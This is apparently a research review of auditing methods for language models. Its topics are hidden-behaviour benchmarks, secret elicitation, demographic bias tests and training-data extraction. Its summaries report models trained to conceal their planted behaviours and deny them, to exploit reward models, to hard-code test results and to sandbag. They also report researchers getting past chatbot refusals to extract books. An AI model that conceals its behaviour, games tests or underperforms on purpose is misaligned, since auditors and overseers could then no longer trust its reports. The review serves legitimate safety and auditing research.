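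User sampling, in which the target model writes the user's messages, can reveal a condition that nobody thought to test. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it with plain chat, and no white-box tool helped. With user sampling, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

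These tools are black-box because they need only text, but the bank's customers can't use them in an ordinary chat window, which doesn't let them write the assistant's words or remove the chat format. For an outside auditor with the same access as a customer, 35.5% is the more relevant figure. She could still send a hundred varied messages, but the results don't show how much that would help, because AuditBench's scaffolded tools all used special forms of sampling.

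The scoring is also generous, because the agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for the other nine. A bank that received ten guesses about its model would want to know which one to believe.

### How the planting method changes the result

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate it. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model that behaves this way, and then told each one that it was PRISM-4. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, either with examples of good denials or with KTO, a method that treats denials as good examples and admissions as bad ones.

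Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and examples of denials, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. In that harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse.

Text completion's overall rate of 58.0% depends heavily on the easier models. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained with documents. Since the four groups are equal in size, this implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained with conversations. The gap is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce similar documents when it continues raw text. That would make text completion a good way to recover training material, but it may not work on a fault that no document describes.

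The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained with documents and examples of denials, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models trained with KTO.

A failed audit can also mean that the model barely learned the behaviour. In the researchers' own tests, every Llama target showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model. However, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, at a rate reliably more than 20 percentage points above that of ordinary Qwen3-14B.

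### When the evidence doesn't reach the conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion without scaffolding.

Tools sometimes distracted the agent. With summaries of Petri transcripts, it found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with plain chat. But it found a behaviour involving animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it spent less time questioning the target directly. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

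In other cases the agent saw the evidence but misunderstood it. In the model that hard-coded test results, a sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Feature attribution could easily have the same problem. If it highlighted "chargeback" in a refused message, the auditor would still have to work out that the rule applied only to new accounts.

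A newer white-box method is meant to avoid this problem by making the target report its behaviour directly. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on to do this and reports 59% success on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best earlier white-box one. The lead over black-box tools may be smaller than that, because the best black-box tool reaches 58.0% in AuditBench's revised results. For that revision, Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in the KTO training data and reran every experiment.

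### Human teams and the problem of training data

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models (systems that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques in that game, and says that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. But when teams combine techniques, their success doesn't show how much each one contributed, so this result doesn't rank the approaches.

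Access to training data would confuse the comparison further. AuditBench credits Marks and colleagues with the idea of planting behaviour by training a model on documents that describe it. A team that could search those documents might find the behaviour described there, without probing the model or computing an attribution. Its success would show the value of the training data, which an outside auditor of the bank's assistant doesn't have.

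In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), human teams had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

A secret fact is an easier target than a hidden objective, because the auditor knows what kind of answer to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, and the third answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman. A small language model acted as auditor, and the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for.

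When the auditor asked directly, the models usually refused to answer. Prefilling the answer with words such as "My secret is:" revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though guessing the gender would be right half the time. Prefilling worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. It worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

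The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active inside the model at that moment. The internal readings were more informative on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use the secret to answer.

In an earlier draft of the study, white-box methods looked much better on the secret-word models. The researchers had trained those models only on material related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it even in unrelated conversations. The final version added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, and the advantage disappeared. *The Model Organism Lottery* tests four white-box techniques on models trained in different ways, and also concludes that success depends strongly on the training method.

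### Behaviour that nobody planted

Real faults may be harder to see inside a model than planted ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. For each case, a language model edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Each complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

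The researchers then used these experiments to test white-box tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to detect because it leaves something inside the model that doesn't fit the context. For example, a secret word may be active there even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and the tools report it along with everything else there. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly linked cause and effect only 0.6% of the time. This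 fits Pando's finding that internal readings mostly showed what was in the input and showed very little of what affected the decision.

The test favours probing in one respect, because the researchers kept only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt could explain. It also leaves out feature attribution, which addresses the link between prompt and behaviour that the other tools missed.

### Why the results don't conflict

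AuditBench and Pando tested different sets of white-box tools, which may explain why white-box methods look less useful in AuditBench. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little in either study. Gradients and relevance patching helped in Pando, but AuditBench didn't test them.

| | Pando | AuditBench | Secret-keeping models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model | 9- and 70-billion-parameter models |
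| What the auditor looked for | A rule over ten named fields | Any concerning behaviour | A secret of a known kind |
| Queries | Ten random inputs | The agent's own choice | Prompts the researchers prepared |
| Feature attribution | Yes | No | No |
| Best result | Stated reasons if true, otherwise relevance patching | Scaffolded text completion | Prefilling |

The tasks also differ in what the auditor has to find. In Pando, the auditor already has the ten fields and examples of both answers, and has to work out which fields matter. Attribution is well suited to that. In AuditBench, the agent first has to find a conversation in which the behaviour appears. If it never mentions Anthropic, it won't get the unusually positive feedback that attribution could help explain. Once it has such a reply, an attribution score might point to the word "Anthropic" faster than trial and error would.

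An auditor who can choose her queries also needs attribution less. Suppose the rule is to answer yes for cars that do 32 miles per gallon or less, and she starts with a car that does 35. Changing one field at a time would show that only fuel economy affects the answer. If the answer is yes at 10 miles per gallon, five more queries are enough to find the exact threshold, because each can halve the remaining range. Deeper rules take more work, since a field may matter only when others have certain values. Even so, Zhong and colleagues name chosen queries as a natural next step, particularly for deeper trees.

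None of these studies gave an auditor both attribution scores and the freedom to choose her own inputs, and none tested the attribution methods that an outside auditor could use on the bank's assistant, such as occlusion, LIME and DBSA.

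## Which approach shows that a model treats groups of people differently?

Researchers have tested whether a model treats groups unequally by swapping names in its input, changing its internal state, and computing attribution scores for the words that reveal a person's group. Name swaps give the most direct evidence because they measure the decision the person receives. They can miss a bias if the auditor picks a weak cue or an unrealistic prompt, and changing the internal state can help expose such a bias. Attribution is mainly useful for choosing cases to test.

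### Matched applications with different names

Economists developed the correspondence test to study employers. In the best-known example, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, they built four pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked the model whether to offer a phone interview. The gap between the groups depends only on the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers:

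*gap = (b − c) / n*

The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the candidate with the White-sounding name got a yes, *c* is the number in which only the candidate with the Black-sounding name did, and *n* is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names.

This estimates the average effect of swapping the name in those applications. Names can change individual answers even when the average is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a gap of only 0.2 points, yet it gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of them. The differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out. Some may have been noise, since temperature zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. An auditor could find out how many by sending the same profile twice.

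Names also reveal more than race. Ethel is probably older than Madison, and some names suggest a rich family or a recent immigrant. If the bank's assistant helps Lakshmi less than Emily, swapping the names can't show whether the model was responding to ethnicity, class or apparent foreignness. Using many names per group averages out the peculiarities of each name, but not a connotation that most of them share.

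### What recent audits found

Haim, Salinas and Nyarko tested 42 prompt templates in 2024. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), models gave worse advice about people with names associated with racial minorities and women, and outcomes were worst for Black women.

Newer models often show the opposite bias, at least in hiring. Of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for 14 tests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between model generations, but their evidence about the earlier generation is weak because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 that they tested.

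*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether an audit's result depends on how the auditor asks. The study sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction.

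The hiring decisions give the most precise estimate. Applications with Black-sounding names received a yes 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White-sounding names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. This interval rules out a large average gap for the applications tested, but it is weaker evidence about applications in general because the study used only 12 base résumés.

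Ranking nearly identical applications can defeat the purpose of an audit. In the ranking test, the models ranked all four applications as tied whenever they differed only in the names, a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a fairness or bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level and position. Only 2% of the models' descriptions of these sets mentioned a fairness test.

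In a follow-up, rewording the instructions seemed to produce an effect of 0.32 against Black-sounding names. The estimate shrank to 0.01 once the researchers accounted for the two groups of names being attached to different applications in the subset they used. If the bank's auditor drops some messages after a technical fault, she should check that each remaining message still has both its Emily and Lakshmi versions.

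### Bias that appears with realistic prompts

Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts short, which can hide bias, according to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by Karvonen and Marks (2025). Their study gave models résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, along with an instruction not to discriminate. With the simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models tested.

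The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps in any setting were about 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the anti-bias instruction, and gaps reached 15 points with some individual wordings. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

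The gap disappeared in the commercial models when they had to reason before answering, and came back when the prompt also told them to "only accept candidates in the top 10%". It isn't clear what in the added text causes the bias. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language on Meta's careers page, but removing it made little difference. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in job advertisements favoured non-White candidates in some open-weight models, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage.

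The bank's auditor should therefore test the assistant with the bank's own system prompt and fee policy, using account histories like those of real customers. Finding no difference between groups when testing the model without these would be weak evidence that the assistant treats them alike.

### Removing race from the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the open-weight models. They ran each model on prompts that mentioned people of different races and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, rescaled, gives a direction *u* that tracks race. At every layer and token, they then replaced the activation *v* with

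*v′ = v − (v·u − m) u*

The number *v·u* measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 3 and −1, the midpoint would be 1, and the edit would set every activation to 1 along that direction. That direction would then give later layers no information about race. The researchers did the same for gender.

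The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Nobody outside the companies could try it on the commercial models, because it requires access to the weights.

The edit also gives evidence about what caused a gap. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The researchers had derived the race direction from prompts unrelated to these colleges, yet neutralising it greatly reduced this gap too. That suggests the models inferred race from the college and used it, though a college can also signal prestige or region.

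### Turning gender up and down

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) change a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations, called a steering vector, instead of neutralising the direction. To find a steering vector for gender, they ran the model on sentences containing gender stereotypes and measured how much more probability it gave to feminine words than to masculine ones. They then averaged the activations, weighted by those differences, with neutral sentences as the zero point.

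To audit a credit decision, they removed explicit mentions of gender from a loan application and changed the model's activation *h* at one layer:

*h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv*

The vector *v* is the gender direction, and *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1. Subtracting *ρv̂* removes any gender signal the application already produced. The auditor then varies *λ* from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end, and fits a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope is the sensitivity score. A slope of −5 means moving from neutral to the feminine end lowers the predicted probability of bad credit by about 5 points.

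The researchers compared this with input swaps on 1,000 loan applications. In the table, negative numbers mean the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women.

| Model | "Female" or "male" stated in the application | Strongly gendered names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
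| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

For Llama, changing the stated gender made almost no difference to the output, but steering made a clear one. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because changing the stated gender compares women with men, while the steering score covers only the distance from neutral to one end of the steering range. Steering from one end to the other would change the output by twice as much.

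Steering and swaps disagreed more in a simulated trial. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, had to convict or acquit a defendant based on one thing the defendant had said. Changing the sentence from mainstream White English to African American English raised the conviction rate by 2.9 percentage points. Describing the defendant as Black instead of White lowered it by 14.7 points. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers raised it by 19.7 points. An auditor who used only the explicit label would have concluded that the model favoured Black defendants.

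### A real dependence or an artefact?

Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will change a model's output, so an auditor needs evidence that the change reflects how the model treats real people. Cyberey and colleagues repeated their tests with a second vector, computed from texts by people writing either as themselves or as someone of another race. In the credit task, the two vectors gave effects in the same direction for all four models and of roughly the same size for Llama. For Saul-7B, the second vector gave 4.6 points instead of 19.7. The researchers suggest the results differed because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales. If so, an auditor can't treat 19.7 points as the size of the bias.

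They also checked whether steering changed how much other information influenced the model. For each field in the loan application, they estimated the share of variation in the model's outputs that the field accounts for on its own. Among the five most influential fields, steering changed this share by no more than 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering didn't affect how the model used credit history and employment. But the first vector came from sentences about gender stereotypes, so it may also have encoded traits such as warmth or ambition, which these fields don't record.

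The more convincing check used ordinary inputs, with first names added to the applications. The most strongly gendered names produced a gap of 4.3 points for Llama, close to the steering result, so a black-box test could find the bias if it used the right cue. The gap fell sharply, to 1.3 points, when the researchers included slightly less one-sided names. This leaves some doubt about whether gender explains the whole 4.3 points, because names given to only one sex may also differ from other names in age, class or origin.

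An auditor could add a control by moving the activations equally far in random directions. If those changes had a similar effect on credit decisions, the result for gender would mean little.

Steering and editing change the model's internal state and measure the result. They don't score the words of the input, so they aren't feature attribution. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully explain which phrases drive the model's behaviour. They also tested only open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models behind commercial services.

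### What a score on the name would add

Suppose the auditor computes an attribution for a message signed "Lakshmi", with "Emily" as the baseline, and the name gets a high score. That score describes only one message, and in other messages the same change of name could have the opposite effect.

A low score for the name doesn't show equal treatment either. An assistant could ignore names but look into 60% of disputed fees from one postcode and 40% from another. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other live in the first postcode, and everyone else lives in the second, the assistant looks into 56% of the first group's disputed fees and 44% of the second's, a gap of 12 points.

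Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, call this indirect influence. Their example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes that closely tracked it. To measure such influence, they change the other features just enough that nobody can predict race from them, run the model again, and record how much its accuracy falls:

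*influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data*

For example, suppose one group tends to have lower account balances. The method assigns the same new balance to customers who are at the same percentile of their own groups, such as the 30th. The balance no longer reveals a customer's group, but customers keep their order within each group. The method alters one feature at a time, so a combination of features might still reveal race.

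It is also hard to apply to a chat assistant. An auditor can change a balance to a new value but has no similar way to adjust a customer's phrasing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work showing that the prose of de-identified résumés still reveals demographic identity, and that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

Name swaps miss indirect influence too, because they leave the postcode unchanged. Attribution might give the postcode a high score and prompt the auditor to test it, but she would still need data on the bank's customers to find out who lives there.

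### Attribution tested against swaps

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attribution can detect bias in models that classify online comments as toxic or not. They used 16 variants of common attribution methods to score words such as "Muslim" or "woman". For comparison, they replaced the word with one for another group and measured how much the model's predicted probability changed.

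With several methods, replacing words that had higher scores tended to change the probability more. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers took 4,000 predictions on comments that mention race and flagged the half with the largest gradients at the identity word. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.0 points in the flagged half and 0.1 points in the rest. Asking a language model to identify the biased predictions worked much worse. GPT-oss-120b flagged 399 of the 4,000 predictions, and swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 4.4 points in those and 2.4 points in the ones it did not flag.

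The best attribution methods for Qwen3-4B used the size of the gradient and ignored its sign. Versions that kept the sign did considerably worse. An auditor could therefore use the best methods to find predictions that depend on a person's group, but she would still need to swap the group in the input to learn which group the model favours.

Attribution was unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, and no attribution method consistently did as well as a swap test on a small validation set. For the newer generative models, the swap test ranked the candidates perfectly, although each model had only four candidates, which differed only in their prompts. Wang and colleagues advise against using attribution to choose between models, partly because it often takes more computation than the swaps.

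Developers could also train a model to hide its bias from attribution scores. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models learned to give sensitive words low importance. In their own experiments, they trained BERT to rely less on identity words, as measured by attribution. After this training, scores based on attention were much worse at finding the remaining bias, while occlusion and most methods based on gradient size still worked. But the training wasn't meant to deceive anyone, so the results are only limited evidence that these methods would work when a developer is trying to hide bias.

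The study covered small classifiers and open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It left out reasoning models because their predictions depended mainly on their own intermediate steps.

### Searching for cues without attribution

An auditor who only wants suggestions about what to test may not need attribution. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 applications and propose details that might affect a decision. Their system then rewrote hundreds or thousands of applications with and without each detail, dropped unpromising details early, and corrected for the number tested. It also discarded any detail that the target model often gave as a reason, because the aim was to find influences that the model leaves out of its explanations.

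The researchers ran the method on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In hiring, it found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and people with Black-sounding names. It also found effects of traits the researchers hadn't specified in advance, such as Spanish fluency and formal writing. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for people with a minority religion.

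All of this needs only text from the model, so an outside auditor could run it on the bank's assistant, though it would take many thousands of queries. She should retest each detected bias on new messages, because about a third of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues detected had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

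## What can each approach reveal about the data a model was trained on?

Black-box probing can show that a model has memorised a text, because the model will sometimes reproduce it. Probing is much worse at showing whether a document was in the training data when the model doesn't reproduce it. Once someone has found a memorised passage, feature attribution can help identify which words in a prompt lead the model to reproduce it.

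Suppose the bank fine-tuned its assistant (trained an existing model further) on old customer correspondence, including a complaint letter from Lakshmi. An auditor might want to know whether a stranger could get the letter's text out of the assistant, or only whether the bank trained it on the letter. Messages that customers send to the assistant now can leak in other ways.

### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

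A model has memorised a text if its weights encode the text specifically enough for someone to recover it. Extraction means getting the model to output the text, word for word or nearly so. In the standard test, the tester gives the model 50 consecutive tokens from a document and checks whether the next 50 tokens it writes, about 38 words, exactly match the document's next 50.

A match is strong evidence because it is unlikely to happen by chance. If a model that had never seen Lakshmi's letter could guess each token correctly half the time, it would get 50 in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The evidence is weaker for predictable text. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about Napoleon losing the Battle of Waterloo, which any large model could reproduce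 without having seen it. The auditor should therefore test a passage about Lakshmi's own complaint rather than the bank's standard privacy notice.

The standard test checks whether a single answer reproduces the passage, but a model that samples its tokens may produce it only occasionally. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) instead computes *p*, the probability that the model continues the prefix with exactly the right 50 tokens. This is the product of the tokens' individual probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 0.9, *p* is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. A tester with the weights can compute *p* in a single pass through the model, but one with only the text output would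 need about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a *p* of 0.1% at least once.

Failing to extract a text is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. The model may refuse, a filter may block the answer, or the tester may need a different prefix. Chat models also tend to reply to text instead of continuing it. The amount of text a tester extracts is therefore a lower bound on how much the model has memorised.

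### The first large extraction from a chatbot

Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop writing in its usual conversational style. Much of what it then wrote was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied from its training data.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes what it calls the first large-scale attack to extract memorised training data from a production chatbot. ChatGPT produced training data 150 times as often under the attack as in normal use. An auditor who tested it only with ordinary questions would have seriously underestimated how much it had memorised.

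Extraction can expose private details as well as published text. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted data, including people's contact details, from GPT-2 and from a production chat model.

### Whole books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract much longer texts. They gave each of four production models the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close to the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first and the researchers had to get around those refusals.

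Exact matching is too strict for a whole book, because one changed word would count as a failure. The researchers' measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book's words that appear in long, nearly exact passages in the right order. To compute it, a program takes these steps:

1. It finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the model's output.
2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than 2 words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
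3. It joins the remaining runs if no more than 10 words separate them, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words that are left and divides by the length of the book.

For example, runs of 60 and 55 words with three different words between them would count as 115 words, but a single run of 90 words would not count at all. The measure therefore misses some copied text but is unlikely to count coincidental matches.

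The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

For comparison, the longest string Nasr and colleagues extracted was just over 4,000 characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But the researchers tried thirteen books, most of which they chose because an open model had memorised them. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less.

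The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ends. None of the models could continue its opening. This makes it less likely that the models guessed the text of the other books or found it online.

Ahmed and colleagues don't rank the models. Each figure comes from one run, with settings they adjusted for each model to get as much text as possible. GPT-4.1's 4.0% still amounts to about 3,200 words. Extraction stopped there because the model refused to go beyond the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more with a more intensive procedure that started again from the opening of each chapter. The tests took place in August and September 2025, so they don't cover later models.

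A model can reproduce elements of a book even when its recall score is zero. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote scenes with the book's characters and similar events. Ahmed and colleagues note that this may matter to courts, since copyright covers more than near-verbatim copying. In two US cases over AI training, the judges noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown the models could output substantial copies of their work.

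### The same books in open models

Cooper and colleagues had more control because they tested 14 open-weight models that continue a text and have no chat training or filters to stop them. They moved a 100-token window through each of 200 books, ten characters at a time, which made about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book when given only the first few words of its first chapter.

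A low result is more informative when the tester has the weights. If Cooper and colleagues compute a probability close to zero, the model will almost never produce that passage from that prefix at the settings they used. When a production model returns little of a book, as GPT-4.1 did (4.0%), it may have memorised little of it, or it may have memorised the whole book and be refusing to output it.

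The open-model results are less useful for predicting what a customer could extract. The auditor of the bank's assistant needs to know what gets past the refusals and filters, which she can learn only by testing the live system.

### Was the letter in the training data?

Membership inference can be used even when the model doesn't reproduce any of its training data. The tester computes a score for Lakshmi's letter and concludes that the letter was in the training data if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-probability the model gives to the letter's tokens, since models usually give higher probabilities to text they were trained on.

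The trouble is that any easily predictable text gets a high score. Many tests therefore subtract the log-probability from a reference model, *q*:

*score = (1/n) Σₜ [ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log q(xₜ | earlier tokens) ]*

Suppose the assistant gives each token of Lakshmi's phone number a probability of 0.4, and the reference model gives each one 0.1. Each token then adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the sum. A standard greeting that both models predict equally well adds nothing.

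Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that most measures of memorisation make some version of this comparison. As their reference model, they train a second model in the same way on the other half of the records. Anything a model can learn from either half, such as how people write addresses, then mostly cancels out. The bank could train such a model, but an outsider would have to use a general-purpose one and risk mistaking the audited model's knowledge of banking for memory of a letter.

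According to these scores, models memorised more private details during fine-tuning when the dataset was smaller or the learning rate was higher. Memorisation also kept growing after the model had stopped improving on unseen text. Stopping training at that point prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details that are hard to predict, such as phone numbers.

In tests on job applications and medical cases, the researchers removed the record from the prompt, so the model could answer correctly only from memory. The bank's auditor needs to take the same precaution, because if the assistant can look up Lakshmi's account, quoting her phone number is not evidence that the number was in its training data.

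### How many false alarms?

As with rare faults, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. The auditor might test 10,000 letters, 100 of which the bank used for training. A test that catches half of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 50 letters correctly and 99 incorrectly. Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate (the share of training documents a test catches) at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

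Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so a test can have a good AUC and still wrongly label too many documents as training data at any useful threshold.

### A test that needs only text

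Most membership tests need the model's probabilities for a text that the tester supplies, which many services don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only the model's written answers. The tester gives the model the first half of a document, asks it to reconstruct the rest, and repeats this 50 or 100 times. Each answer's coverage is the share of the real second half that it reproduces in matching sequences of at least a set length. With a five-token minimum, an answer that contains matching sequences of 12 and 8 tokens from a 100-token second half has 20% coverage. The highest coverage among the answers can serve as the document's score.

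The researchers tested this on Wikipedia in two ways. The first test compared articles from before 2017, the presumed training documents, with articles written after 1 March 2024. The second compared old and new versions of the same article summaries. The table gives the AUC for each test.

| Model and method | Articles from different periods | Versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, coverage | 0.67 | 0.59 |
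| GPT-4, coverage | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, coverage | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Llama 65B, coverage | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 65B, best method using probabilities | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o are more resistant to membership inference. The second column supports that conclusion, but the first shows the opposite. GPT-4o may do well in the first test because it knows more about the world before 2017. That knowledge could help it guess parts of an old article without having memorised the wording, but it would help little with an article about an event in 2024.

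The second test may be too hard. A new version of a summary can keep much of the old wording, so the model may have trained on part of a text labeled as unseen. The researchers reduced this problem by requiring a minimum difference between versions. They report only AUC for these tests, so an auditor wouldn't know how many false accusations to expect.

### When a test detects the date

Comparing texts from different periods is a problem for many membership tests. *CheckMIABench* (2026) gives the example of WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. A simple classifier based only on which words a text contains can separate the two groups, so a membership test that scores well on this benchmark may be detecting when an article was written.

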